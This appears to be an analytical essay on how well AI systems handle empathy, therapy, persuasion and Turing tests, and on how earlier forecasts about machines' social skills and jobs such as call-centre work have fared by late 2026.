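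Dolan (2026), in *Study finds AI chatbots can conduct basic therapy sessions*, reports that researchers scored a chatbot's live sessions on a scale that psychologists use for human therapists. The sessions used cognitive behavioural therapy, in which clients learn to notice and question unhelpful thoughts. The chatbot showed a great deal of empathy, but it struggled to adapt the techniques consistently to each user.

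A warm sentence about grief suits almost anyone who is grieving, and language models are trained on thousands of them. Choosing the right cognitive behavioural therapy exercise is harder, because it requires finding out what a particular client believes and then changing the plan. Language models had similar trouble adjusting to the other side when they bargained. Most of the forecasters would have expected machines to find the therapy easier, because it has named techniques and written manuals and so looks more routine than warmth.

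*Therapeutic Functions in Large Language Model Responses to Emotional Disclosures* examined how three leading models responded to simulated messages from people in distress. Nearly every response acknowledged the person's feelings, and two thirds explained where the feelings came from, but only about a third invited the person to think about it. This habit of explaining more often than asking may contribute to the problem. Suppose Dan writes that he can't bring himself to sell his father's car. A model might tell him that the car is his last link to his father. A therapist would be more likely to ask what selling it would mean to him, and might learn that he feels guilty about not having visited his father for a year. The model's answer sounds more perceptive, but if it is wrong, Dan may never mention the guilt.

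Claude invited people to reflect in about two thirds of its responses and Gemini in fewer than one in ten, so developers' choices in post-training seem to make a large difference. Language models are probably not inherently limited in this respect.

### Companion chatbots and offline relationships

Many people already use AI for emotional support. Leiden University (2026) describes a survey of 4,600 people in several countries, in which those who did so mostly wanted help with stress and anxiety, and often with their relationships. The University of Manchester cites a survey in which 66% of people aged 25 to 34 in the UK had discussed an emotional problem with a chatbot instead of a loved one. If that figure is roughly right, a mild preference for humans in an experiment is a poor predictor of whether people will turn to a human or a chatbot in daily life.

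Whether emotional support from chatbots is good for people depends partly on what it replaces. *Emotionally intelligent AI chatbots improve mental health but destroy real-world social ties* (Petrova, 2026) reports on a study in *Psychology & Marketing* that found both effects, though "destroy" is the headline's word and the article describes a trade-off. Zhao mentions earlier survey research with colleagues on Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters, which linked heavier involvement with these companions to lower well-being, but unhappy people may be more likely to seek out a companion.

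*Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness* (Petrova, 2026) describes an experiment that avoids that problem. Some participants texted a randomly chosen peer every day, and others chatted with a highly supportive AI. Loneliness fell over time among those who texted a person, but not among those who chatted with the AI. The peer was presumably no expert at comforting people, and might well have lost to the AI in a comparison of single messages. But a peer can remember you, need something from you in return and eventually meet you for coffee. A machine can be good at making people feel understood after a message without making them less lonely after several weeks.

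Machines that comfort people might also change how people treat each other. *Go Cry to Gpt* (Shastry and Gray, 2026) reports four studies in which people who saw AI as capable of empathy were more willing to leave comforting to ChatGPT and spent less time comforting others. But AI can also help people comfort each other. *Human 2.0?*, a review, describes a randomised trial in which an AI gave people suggestions as they wrote supportive messages. Their messages became more empathic, especially if they had previously found giving support difficult, and they didn't seem to become dependent on the suggestions.

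### Whether empathy requires feeling, effort or choice

Some critics think that none of these experiments is about empathy. Carlos Montemayor, Jodi Halpern and Abrol Fairweather argued in 2022 that empathic AI in health care faces obstacles in principle. They held that a doctor's own emotional response to a patient is part of how the doctor understands what matters to that patient. They thought a machine without emotions could only imitate this, however accurately it labelled the patient's feelings.

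In a 2023 article called *AI will never convey the essence of human empathy*, the psychologist Anat Perry put more weight on the effort empathy takes. People have a limited supply of empathy, so when a friend spends an evening listening to you, the friend has chosen you over other people and activities, which shows that you matter to them. A chatbot gives up nothing by listening and will listen to anyone, so even if it wrote exactly what the friend said, its words couldn't show that you matter to it.

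Defenders of empathic AI reply that what counts is whether the recipient feels comforted and cared for. A machine doesn't get tired of a caller's problems or favour people who resemble it, and it is available to people who have nobody else. *Do you feel like (A)I feel?*, a reply to Perry, adds that the value of empathy can't depend only on the recipient's attitude towards the person giving it. A parent's empathy is good for a child whether or not the child thinks the parent means it, and therapy can help someone who distrusts psychologists. This is a good objection to the view that AI support must be worthless because people look down on it. It is less effective against the view that empathy requires feeling, because the parent in the example does feel something.

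The two sides have done much of the research themselves. Perry co-authored the nine studies on the label effect. Cameron and Michael Inzlicht, who had earlier written an article in praise of empathic AI, co-authored the choice studies with a third researcher. To their credit, they reported that people preferred humans.

Evidence can test several parts of the dispute. If a doctor needs feelings to notice what matters to a patient, then machines without feelings should keep missing it. The chatbot that couldn't adapt its therapy to the user fits that prediction, but it may just have lacked the right training. A later model that adapted as well as good therapists do would count heavily against the claim. Perry's argument about effort has already been tested. In all four choice studies, participants thought that more effort had gone into the AI's replies than into the human ones. They may have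 been judging by the length and care of the writing, or answering as if the AI were a person. Either way, a reply doesn't have to come from a human to appear effortful. Perry's argument fits better with the people who waited for a human to read their story, since they expected no reply and so can't have been waiting for better advice.

Researchers can also test whether comfort from a machine lasts, whether it leaves people lonelier after a year, and whether the label effect fades as people get used to chatbots. They still can't test whether a machine feels anything, or measure whether comfort is worth less when no one is giving it. That last question is about value, as was much of Weizenbaum's objection. Suppose Dan confides in someone online for a year, feels better, and then learns that he was talking to a program. A psychologist could record how he felt before and after he found out, but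 couldn't establish whether he had been missing anything in the meantime.

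## 2023 to 2026: The predictions revised and tested against work

ChatGPT came out in November 2022, nine years after Frey and Osborne named social intelligence as a bottleneck. In *Generative AI and the Future of Work* (2023), they returned to their forecast and asked whether they had underestimated how much machines would soon be able to do. McKinsey changed its predicted dates the same year. By December 2026, there was enough evidence to check many of these revisions and to compare the older job predictions with employment figures.

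### Frey and Osborne's concession

Frey and Osborne accepted that chatbots could now do many things that used to require social intelligence. The chatbots they had known in 2013 included Eugene Goostman, which had convinced 29% of the judges in a 2012 contest that it was human by posing as a boy from Odessa whose poor English excused its mistakes. They had concluded from such limited programs that socially demanding jobs were safe. They pointed out that their 2013 paper had also said what a program would need to make a subtle joke: a large collection of human jokes and a way to measure its performance. Language models now had both, but Frey and Osborne had not applied the idea to conversation in general.

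Their new rule was that AI could do any task a person can do remotely. Frey (2023), in *Generative AI has potential to disrupt labour markets*, added that the more transactional a relationship is, the easier it is to automate. They expected people to keep work that depends on meeting in person, on trust and on long relationships. One of their examples was Amazon, which gave its biggest brands a human account manager and used AI to negotiate contracts too small to be worth a person's time.

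The concession has held up very well for typed conversation. Since 2023, models have changed people's opinions more than champion debaters could, and have written messages that strangers found more compassionate than those of crisis-line volunteers. Walmart's chatbot, which negotiated small contracts for things like shopping carts, fits the remark about transactions. But remote work also includes sales calls and a lawyer's ten-year correspondence with a client, and there is much less evidence that machines can do either well.

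### Programs that pass as human

In 2013, Frey and Osborne cited failed Turing tests as evidence that conversation was hard for computers. That evidence is now out of date. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) had interrogators type to a person and a program at the same time for up to five minutes, then choose which was human. They ran 1,023 of these games with students and online workers, and later repeated the experiment with 15-minute games. Some models received little more than an instruction to convince the interrogator that they were human. Others also received the persona of an introverted young person who used slang and knew about internet culture.

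| Program | Persona | Chosen as the human, 5-minute games | Chosen as the human, 15-minute games |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Yes | 73% | Not tested |
| GPT-5 | Yes | Not tested | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Yes | 56% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | No | 38% | Not tested |
| GPT-4.5 | No | 36% | Not tested |
| ELIZA | No | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o | No | 21% | Not tested |

Interrogators chose GPT-4.5 as the human more often than the 50% expected from guessing, probably because the persona matched their idea of a human better than many real participants did. Turing had predicted only that interrogators would be right no more than 70% of the time. Both GPT-4.5 and LLaMa met that standard even without the persona, since interrogators were right 64% of the time with GPT-4.5 and 62% with LLaMa.

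The persona still weakens the result as evidence of social skill. Jones and Bergen wrote it, so they supplied some of the insight into what would seem human, much as Weizenbaum had done for ELIZA. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, removed most of this help. They showed ChatGPT 5.2 the description of the game that human players received and had it write its own instructions. Then 36 judges questioned it and a human in Finnish, in games lasting 30 to 100 minutes. Segersven and Henttonen had expected the model to fail, because there is far less Finnish than English text to learn from. However, only 17 judges correctly identified the human, while 16 chose the model and 3 were undecided. With so few judges, the experiment could have missed a modest ability to tell the two apart, but it shows that the model was not easy to spot.

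Interrogators mostly tested social skills. According to Jones and Bergen, they asked about opinions, emotions, humour or experiences in half of the games, and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Questions about human experiences were among the least effective, probably because models are trained on so much writing about them. Interrogators did best when they typed something bizarre. A short chat with a stranger is an easy social situation, so passing doesn't show that a model could calm an angry customer. But programs couldn't manage even a short chat in 2013, and this failure was one of the main reasons for thinking that the social bottleneck would last.

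Spoken versions of the test are harder for machines. For *Human or Machine?*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) recorded people talking to nine voice systems, including versions of GPT-4o and Gemini, and asked 397 listeners whether the second speaker was human. Listeners judged the systems to be human between 7% and 31% of the time, compared with 87% for real people in English and 70% in Chinese.

Other raters scored the voice systems close to humans on logic and on remembering the conversation, so misunderstanding does not explain why the systems failed. They did much worse at expressing emotion, stressing the right words and varying their rhythm, and they rarely hesitated or said "um". The systems dated from 2025, and voices have improved since. Even so, Hugging Face's *Introducing Real World VoiceEQ* (2026) reports that in July 2026 voice AI still did worse in real conversations than its near-human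 benchmark scores suggested.

### Whether models were near their limit

Frey and Osborne also suggested that language models might not get much better than they were in 2023. They repeated their reasons that October in an opinion piece, *Jobs will be automated, but not because of the latest Generative AI* (Frey and Osborne, 2023). They argued that models had already been trained on a large share of the internet, and that poor AI-written text would make the rest less useful. They added that many people expected chips to stop improving at their usual rate around 2025, and that training used a lot of expensive energy.

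This was their worst forecast of 2023. GPT-4 solved three quarters of Kosinski's false-belief tasks, and only two years later reasoning models passed most of the altered stories that GPT-4's predecessor had failed. Models also did better on Turing tests. According to *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4 with its best prompt had passed in 49.7% of games in an earlier, simpler version of the test, compared with 66% for human participants. GPT-4.5 then reached 73% in the harder version, where it competed directly with a person.

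The forecast had an exception for "major breakthroughs", and training models to reason could count as one. If it does, it is hard to see what could have counted against the forecast, because someone can nearly always find a breakthrough behind a large improvement. The exception also doesn't cover GPT-4.5, which OpenAI made mainly by scaling up pre-training, the approach that Frey and Osborne expected to reach its limits.

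A related argument was that models trained on ordinary writing would produce ordinary writing, and so would compete with average people rather than stars. For persuasion, this was wrong by 2026, when models beat world-champion debaters. After pre-training, though, a model that has learned to imitate both good and bad writers can learn from ratings to write more like the good ones. It can also write far faster than any debater.

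### Trust and long relationships

The claim that long relationships will remain with people is still open. Part of it is true because a language model has no body and can't meet anyone in person. Frey and Osborne's other reasons were less conclusive, because they show that trust is valuable but not that a machine couldn't earn it. They cited research showing that some doctors are much better than others at getting patients to take life-saving medicines, and thought that trust probably helped. They also noted that venture capitalists relied more on people they already knew when the pandemic stopped them from meeting new ones.

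Researchers have barely begun to test machines on people who know each other. Wellyanto and colleagues built a system that imitated one of the researchers, using ten years of that person's messages, and tested it on 20 friends and colleagues. Each friend exchanged messages with two hidden partners for up to ten minutes. When the partners were the system and the real researcher, friends identified the researcher in 13 of 20 rounds. When the partners were the system and another friend pretending to be the researcher, friends chose the system in 7 of 10 rounds. Guessing could easily have produced either result. Players had to discuss set topics, such as how to rescue a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper, and could not ask about shared memories. This made the game fairer to the impersonators but excluded much of what friends know about each other.

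A machine that can sound like a friend for ten minutes may not be able to keep a client for ten years. Studies of emotional support over longer periods have had mixed results. Therabot's users formed a bond with it over four weeks, but daily chats with another supportive AI did not make people less lonely. Nobody has followed people and their chatbots for long enough to settle the question.

### McKinsey's new dates

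In 2023 McKinsey also moved the dates by which it expected machines to match the median worker. The table gives the approximate years in McKinsey's chart.

| Ability | 2017 estimate | 2023 estimate | Years earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural-language understanding | 2055 | 2025 | 30 |
| Social and emotional sensing | 2037 | 2030 | 7 |
| Coordination with multiple agents | 2045 | 2035 | 10 |
| Social and emotional output | 2048 | 2031 | 17 |
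| Social and emotional reasoning | 2050 | 2033 | 17 |

McKinsey now expected machines to understand language first and to catch up on emotional skills five to eight years later. This order makes more sense than the old one, but the gap is hard to justify, because a model that understands a letter about a divorce has already understood much about the writer's feelings.

Even the revised dates were too late for written work. By 2025, language models had outscored people on tests of recognising, understanding and managing emotions, and raters had preferred GPT-4's comforting messages to those of trained volunteers. If "median human performance" means matching an ordinary person in writing, machines reached it in all three emotional skills by about 2025.

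McKinsey meant tasks that people do at work, though, and many of those involve speech. The voice systems that Li and colleagues tested in 2025 were clearly below human level at expressing emotion, so 2031 may be a good estimate for spoken output. Some work also involves sensing emotion in faces and voices, as when a receptionist has to notice that a visitor is upset before the visitor speaks. The estimate for that skill remains to be scored in 2030.

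McKinsey's *The economic potential of generative AI* moved the earliest possible date for median human-level language understanding to 2023, from 2027 in its 2017 analysis. Machines might therefore already have reached that level, four years before the earliest date in the old range. Yet McKinsey also narrowed the gaps between its early and late scenarios, citing greater confidence. After moving a central estimate by 30 years, it had better reason to widen them.

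### Newer claims that human skills are safe

Researchers and organisations have continued to publish lists of skills that they say AI will not replace. Loaiza and Rigobon, the MIT researchers who contrasted detecting an emotion with sharing it, call their list EPOCH, for empathy, presence, opinion (including judgement and ethics), creativity and hope (including leadership). They argue that jobs relying on these abilities have been growing and are more likely to gain from AI than to disappear.

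In EPOCH, presence requires a body, ethics is partly about who ought to decide, and empathy requires feeling. A machine that comforted people perfectly in writing would contradict none of these claims, so the framework is hard to refute by testing what machines can do. Its evidence from job growth has the same weakness as Deming's, because it is about what employers have wanted rather than what machines can learn.

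The World Economic Forum's *Future of Jobs Report 2025*, working with data from the job site Indeed, assessed how well generative AI could replace people in more than 2,800 skills. It found no skill with a very high potential for replacement, and put empathy and active listening among the safest. But the ratings came from GPT-4o, a language model that was assessing its own abilities. Language models learn what to write about empathy from human authors, many of whom believed that machines would never have it. Psychologists had by then published much better evidence, from comparisons in which people rated AI replies as more compassionate than human ones.

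### Have call-centre jobs vanished?

Frey and Osborne forecast that call-centre operators, telemarketers and travel agents would "vanish" but gave no date, so the forecast can't yet be proved wrong. By late 2026 call-centre employment had started to fall but was nowhere near vanishing.

Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, from October 2026, puts worldwide headcount 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Headcount had fallen year on year for eight straight quarters, the first such decline since at least 2009. Other office jobs in the same middle-income countries kept growing, so a general slump probably doesn't explain the decline. Newsway, a South Korean business site, reported that Goldman Sachs had also found slower job growth since late 2022 in industries exposed to AI, especially call centres.

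The number of full-time customer service representatives in the United States fell 10.6%, from 2.157 million in 2023 to 1.928 million in 2025, according to FRED's *Employed full time* (2026). Almost all of the decline came in 2024. AI kept improving in 2025 but the number hardly changed, so AI is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The number was also still higher in 2025 than in 2021.

Some of the jobs may have moved abroad. Rogelberg reports in *The AI boom hasn't stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore workers* that overseas call-centre employment was still growing quickly in 2026. Sellers (2026) describes continued growth in the Philippines in *AI was supposed to gut the outsourcing industry. So far, it hasn't*, despite Sam Altman's forecast that customer support would be "totally gone". This growth is hard to reconcile with Revelio Labs' figures, which show call centres stalling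 or shrinking in middle-income countries as well. The sources may be counting different things, because the outsourcing industry also includes work such as accounting and software, but Altman's forecast has not come true on either account.

The fall may have been small because few employers have cut staff. *AI's effect on customer service headcount* (Gibson, 2026) reports a survey of 275 customer service managers by the research firm Gartner, in which only 21% said their organisation had cut human agents because of AI. Those organisations cut an average of 16.7% of their agents over 18 months, which would be about 3.5% of agents across all the organisations surveyed if they were the same size. Many more managers, 45%, reported a hiring freeze, which can shrink a call centre considerably without dismissals because people leave these jobs often.

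Even where jobs have disappeared, machines with social skills may not have replaced the workers. Frey and Osborne cite a study in which customer service agents became 14% more productive when an AI assistant helped them. At that rate, a company could handle the same number of calls with about 12% fewer agents, although a person would still talk to every customer. Employment could therefore fall by 5% or 10% even if AI only helped the agents.

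Forecasts for the next few years differ widely. The research firm Forrester expects that half of call-centre staff could lose their jobs by 2030, according to a Bloomberg article summarised by the Russian site Lenta.ru. US government projections, reproduced in Singulariki's *Job outlook*, show the number of telemarketers falling by 22.1% between 2024 and 2034. Travel agents are a poor test of social skills because booking websites had taken over much of their work long before chatbots could hold a conversation.

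### Companies that brought people back

Some companies cut jobs too early. The payments company Klarna announced in 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 agents. A year later its chief executive said the company had focused too much on cost and the quality of service had fallen as a result, and Klarna began recruiting people again. In 2025 Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 jobs after introducing a voice bot, then reversed the decision within weeks. The staff union said calls had been increasing.

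In the Gartner survey, 7% of managers said their organisations had rehired people after earlier cuts, and another 11% said theirs planned to within 18 months. If the 7% all came from the 21% that had cut jobs because of AI, a third of those organisations had already rehired. Kathy Ross, a Gartner analyst, told Gibson that companies make this mistake when they cut staff based on what they expect AI to do rather than what it has done.

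These reversals are evidence that the systems did not work well enough in ordinary use, but not necessarily that they lacked social skill. A chatbot that can't find an order or change a booking will annoy customers even if it apologises kindly. To tell whether empathy was the problem, we would need to know which calls went wrong, and neither Klarna's statement nor the survey includes that information.

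### Sales, counselling, teaching and care

The jobs that forecasters considered safest have shown no comparable decline. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026) counts 4.3 million home health and personal care aides in the United States in May 2025, more than in any other occupation. Another 9.1 million people worked in education. Each figure is a single estimate based on three years of survey responses, so a sudden drop would be slow to appear. Still, the figures would be visibly lower if AI had replaced a large share of carers or teachers.

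Most of this is weak evidence for a social bottleneck. A home health aide talks to patients but also helps them out of bed, washes them and notices when they haven't eaten. A chatbot with perfect social skills could do only the talking. Primary-school teachers also have to keep 25 children safe in a room. About 1.2 million of the 1.4 million in the United States work in the public sector, where budgets and regulations determine how many are employed. A good tutoring program might teach fractions better than a teacher and still leave the number of teachers unchanged.

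Frey and Osborne rated retail sales as very likely to be automatable in 2013, but there were still 3.9 million retail salespeople in May 2025. Their continued employment doesn't show that machines can't charm customers, because salespeople also do physical tasks such as unlocking fitting rooms. A fall in their number wouldn't show that machines had learned to do so either, since shops compete with websites that sell without conversation.

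Counselling is the best test of the four because much of it is conversation and can happen online. Many people already talk to chatbots about their problems, yet the US government projects that the number of mental health counsellors will grow by about 17% between 2024 and 2034. Both can be true if chatbots mainly serve people who would not otherwise have seen a counsellor, as Colby hoped his program would. The forecasters who expected people to keep these jobs have been right so far, but widespread use of chatbots is very recent, and any effect on the number of jobs may take years to appear.

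### Skill, law, liability, cost and preference

An employer may keep a person in a job for reasons unrelated to what machines can do. In August 2025 Illinois banned companies from offering therapy through AI, while allowing licensed therapists to use it for tasks such as paperwork. Chatbots had encouraged suicide in some cases, so the ban partly reflects doubts about performance. But it would still apply to a program as good as the best therapist in the state.

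Liability, by contrast, makes mistakes expensive without forbidding anything. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whose grandmother had died, because the airline's chatbot had wrongly said that passengers could claim a bereavement discount after their trip. Frey and Osborne had predicted that firms would hesitate to entrust valued customers to a program that invents facts. Inventing facts is a failure of reliability rather than social skill, so a more accurate model could remove this obstacle without having better social skills.

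Whether automation saves money depends on wages as well as the cost of software. McKinsey expected companies to adopt automation more slowly in countries such as India and Mexico, because wages there are lower. This may be part of the reason American companies still hire call-centre workers abroad. If so, those workers have kept their jobs because their wages are low, which gives them much less security than a skill that no machine can match.

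People's preference for a human over a machine varies with the task. About three quarters of Walmart's suppliers preferred its chatbot to a human negotiator, whereas participants in the empathy experiments chose a human slightly more often than an AI. As Colvin predicted, such preferences can protect a job even when the machine is better, but only if customers get a choice and will pay for the person. A caller who would rather talk to a human may still get a chatbot because the company has decided that meeting this preference doesn't justify paying a salary.

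Frey and Osborne's 2013 prediction about socially demanding occupations runs until about 2033, and employment so far is consistent with it. They expected these jobs to survive because computers would lack social intelligence, but jobs can survive for other reasons, such as legal restrictions. Illinois bans AI therapy, so the number of counsellors there is hardly evidence about the social skills of people or chatbots. If the state lifted the ban and clients stayed with their human counsellors, that would be good evidence that people offer something chatbots don't.

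## What the record implies for forecasting the limits of AI

The table lists the main predictions that machines would lack a social skill, or would leave social work to people, with a verdict on each as of December 2026. "Standing" means that a prediction held until its deadline. In one of the predictions, the AI pioneer Herbert Simon forecast in 1960 that twenty years later people would still have their greatest advantage in a few kinds of work, including services "where face-to-face human interaction is of the essence" (quoted in Muehlhauser 2016, a review of early AI forecasts for the funder Open Philanthropy).

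| Author | Year | Prediction | Kind | Horizon | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jefferson | 1949 | No machine will feel grief or pleasure | In-principle | Never | Untestable |
| Turing's critics | 1950 | No machine will make someone fall in love with it | In-principle | Never | Refuted |
| Herbert Simon | 1960 | People will keep their advantage in face-to-face services | Job | 1980 | Standing |
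| Weizenbaum | 1977 | Computers cannot understand love and loneliness | In-principle | Never | Untestable, if understanding means feeling |
| Levy and Murnane | 2004 | Complex communication will remain work for people | Job | None | Still open |
| Frey and Osborne | 2013 | Computers will not soon take over persuading | Capability | "Soon" | Refuted for typed persuasion if "soon" includes 2026; standing if it meant ten years |
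| Frey and Osborne | 2013 | Computers are unlikely to replace socially demanding occupations | Job | 2023 to 2033 | Still open |
| Autor | 2014 | Jobs that mix routine and interpersonal tasks will resist automation | Job | "Next few decades" | Still open |
| Colvin | 2015 | People will insist that other people do certain work | Acceptance | None | Still open |
| Deming | 2015 | People will keep their advantage in working with others | Job | None | Still open |
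| McKinsey | 2017 | Machines will need 20 to 33 years to match typical workers' emotional skills | Capability | 2037 to 2050 | Refuted in writing; open for speech and faces |
| McKinsey Global Institute | 2018 | The need for workers' social skills will grow faster | Job | 2030 | Still open |
| Lee | 2018 | Machines cannot love | In-principle | Never | Untestable |
| Lee | 2018 | Jobs built on compassion will remain for people | Job | None | Still open |
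| McKinsey | 2023 | Machines will need 7 to 10 years to match those emotional skills | Capability | 2030 to 2033 | Refuted in writing; open for speech and faces |
| Frey and Osborne | 2023 | Language models may not get much better without a major breakthrough | Capability | None | Refuted |
| Frey and Osborne | 2023 | Work that depends on trust and long relationships will stay with people | Job | None | Still open |

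### Will the next prediction fail too?

If every doubtful case counts against the forecaster, five of these predictions have failed and one stands. It is tempting to conclude that the next claim about what machines cannot do will fail as well. The rule of succession, a formula that goes back to the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, turns this argument into a number. If *s* out of *n* resolved claims failed, the chance that the next resolved claim will also be a failure is

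(*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

The formula adds one failure and one success to the observed cases, so it gives 50% with no evidence and never reaches 100%, however long the run of failures. For the table's five failures in six cases, it gives (5 + 1) / (6 + 2), or 75%. But six cases are very few, and on the same assumptions the true failure rate could easily be anywhere from about 48% to 95%.

The 75% also depends on how one scores the doubtful cases. If "soon" meant ten years, Frey and Osborne's remark about persuading holds. McKinsey's dates were for tasks at work, many of which involve speech, so both sets could count as unresolved.

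| How the doubtful cases count | Failed | Standing | Chance that the next one fails | The same, corrected for selective memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All as failures | 5 | 1 | 75% | 50% |
| "Soon" meant ten years | 4 | 2 | 63% | 36% |
| "Soon" meant ten years, and McKinsey's dates are open | 2 | 2 | 50% | 25% |

The last column assumes that people are three times as likely to remember a failed claim as one that stood, because a confident "never" that turned out wrong usually makes a better anecdote than a correct forecast. Suppose 40 claims failed and 40 stood, and people remember 12 of the failures and 4 of the others. Three quarters of the claims they remember failed, although only half of all the claims did. The correction divides the odds of failure among remembered claims by three, so odds of 3 to 1 become even. Nobody has measured the real ratio, but even this moderate bias removes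 most of the apparent reason to doubt the next forecaster.

Timing also biases the count. A claim that machines will never do something can be refuted at any time but never confirmed, so undated claims like Levy and Murnane's enter the count only if they fail. Eight predictions in the table are still open, all of them about jobs or what people will accept. No job claim has failed yet. The 75% comes almost entirely from claims about what machines can do, so it is a poor guide to whether therapists will keep their jobs.

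### One cause behind five failures

The rule of succession treats each claim as an independent test, but language models refuted all five of the failed claims within a few years of each other. If nobody had built such models, all five might still be open, so the failures shouldn't count as five independent pieces of evidence. Counting them as one gives (1 + 1) / (2 + 2), or 50%, and correcting for memory lowers this to 25%.

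Several of the economists' predictions also relied on the same premise, Polanyi's point that people can't write down the rules they follow. They all lost that support when programs learned from examples instead. The job predictions may still come true for other reasons.

Knowing why the earlier claims failed is more useful than knowing how many did, because a shared cause can also make the next failure much more likely than any of these rates suggest. For example, developers can train voice models on recorded speech much as they trained language models on text, so whatever refuted the earlier claims could also refute the claim that AI will not comfort callers by telephone as well as trained volunteers do. The claim that worshippers will never accept a robot priest is different, because better training might not change their minds.

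### Predictions that machines would succeed too soon

Forecasters have overestimated machines at least as often as they have underestimated them. In 1957 Simon said a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, and it took forty. The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that machines would be solving the hardest problems in science by about 1978. By 1970 he had moved his date for a machine cleverer than any person to about 1994, give or take ten years.

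Muehlhauser found that this early optimism was real but that later writers exaggerate it. A 1970 article in *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, as predicting that within three to eight years a machine would be able to "play office politics, tell a joke, have a fight". Minsky denied saying it, and the article misnamed Alan Turing "Ronald". Simon's most famous prediction, that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do, comes from the same passage as his forecast about face-to-face services. He correctly predicted which work people would keep, even though he expected machines to become capable far too soon.

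People remember optimistic predictions about AI selectively, as they do pessimistic ones. Most experts at the time were more cautious than the famous quotations suggest. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, only 27% expected human-level machines within twenty years, and 42% thought they would take more than fifty.

*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) analysed 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. About a third put it 16 to 25 years after the prediction was made. One suggested explanation is that such a date is near enough to make the forecaster's work seem important but too far off for a mistake to embarrass them during their career. Frey and Osborne's "decade or two" overlaps with this range, and McKinsey's 2017 estimate of twenty years for sensing emotion falls within it, although both were wary of expecting too much from machines.

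The paper is best known for finding that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's. That finding was a mistake, as Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, showed and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. They had apparently misread a spreadsheet column, which recorded how people had arrived at their predictions, not whether they were experts. The inventor Ray Kurzweil appeared in both groups. Armstrong then sorted the predictions by who had made them:

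| Group | Predicted AI in 10 to 25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers on human-level AI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

The groups differ, although the data are sparse. People who worked on human-level AI were the most optimistic, perhaps because optimists are more likely to choose that work.

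No machine had human-level intelligence in 2012, so all 15 predictions of it whose dates had passed by then had failed. By the rule of succession, the next such prediction has a 16/17, or 94%, chance of failing. Suppose one person says that AI will be able to do a therapist's job by 2036, and another says that it won't. Going by the record of optimists, the first has a 94% chance of being wrong. Going by the record of pessimists, the second has a 75% chance of being wrong. Exactly one of them will be wrong, so the two chances should add up to 100%, but they add up to 169%. The two rates come from different kinds of prediction, and the forecast depends almost entirely on which kind the forecaster counts.

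Armstrong and Sotala concluded that people should be much less certain about any predicted date for AI. That seems right, but a forecast can also be too vague to be useful. In 1977 John McCarthy said that the necessary breakthroughs would take "five to 500 years".

### Altman's forecast about persuasion

In an October 2023 post that Tadepalli quotes, Sam Altman predicted that AI would achieve "superhuman persuasion" well before it became superhuman in general intelligence. He predicted the order of the two events but gave no date for either.

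Altman predicted that machines would be better than people at persuasion well before they were better at everything. Part of this is close to true by definition. A machine that was better at everything would also be better at persuasion, so persuasion could hardly come later. The forecast could be wrong only about "well before", and Altman did not say how long that is.

The verdict also depends on what counts as superhuman. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), an earlier version of the paper on the contests with debaters and canvassers, reported that AI was reliably more persuasive than experts in typed conversations. That would count as superhuman on a narrow definition. Linch's much broader definition, which AI is not close to meeting, requires it to be meaningfully better in several important ways than the best human persuaders, such as Bill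 Clinton talking to people in person.

The term "general intelligence" is just as flexible. Altman's essay *The Gentle Singularity* describes existing systems as "smarter than people in many ways". If that were enough, the two events would have happened at about the same time, or in the wrong order.

Altman's forecast that AI would become superhuman at persuasion well before it became superhuman in general looks right so far if persuasion means winning typed arguments and general intelligence means being better than people at nearly all mental work. But these definitions set an easy standard for persuasion and a hard one for general intelligence, so the forecast is best treated as unresolved. If AI becomes superhuman in general by 2028, it will have become superhuman at typed persuasion about two years earlier, and people will disagree about whether that is "well before".

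*Risks from AI persuasion* gave a sensible reason to expect this order, arguing that persuasion suits machine learning because conversations are short and developers can easily collect large amounts of feedback on whether the persuasion worked. The evidence is mixed, since feedback from earlier conversations made open models noticeably more persuasive but helped the leading commercial ones much less.

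### Explanations for the errors

Turing thought that his critics were generalising from the clumsy machines they had seen, and later forecasters did the same. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2021 January 01*, the roboticist Brooks (2021) compared GPT-3 to a ouija board and wrote that its ramblings "will not let it be part of any serious product". Less than two years later, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which ran on an improved version of GPT-3. Optimists also generalise from current machines. Colby saw a short conversation that worked and expected useful therapy to follow. This habit explains misplaced confidence, but forecasters can't use it to predict how long current limitations will last, and some past limitations lasted seventy years.

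Other forecasters assumed engineers would keep using the same method. The economists thought someone would have to write down the rules of conversation. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made a stronger version of this argument in 1965. Muehlhauser thinks Dreyfus was largely right about the AI of the time, but notes that he often called something impossible for a "digital computer" when he meant a computer programmed with the techniques of the 1960s. Any new technique could prove such claims false if they were taken literally.

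Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, was more careful. In 1961 he said that language translation and pattern recognition might need a different type of computer, in which no single component had a simple, describable job. Language models are much like this, except that they are a new type of program running on ordinary digital computers. Shannon's caution has held up better because he specified which machines he meant.

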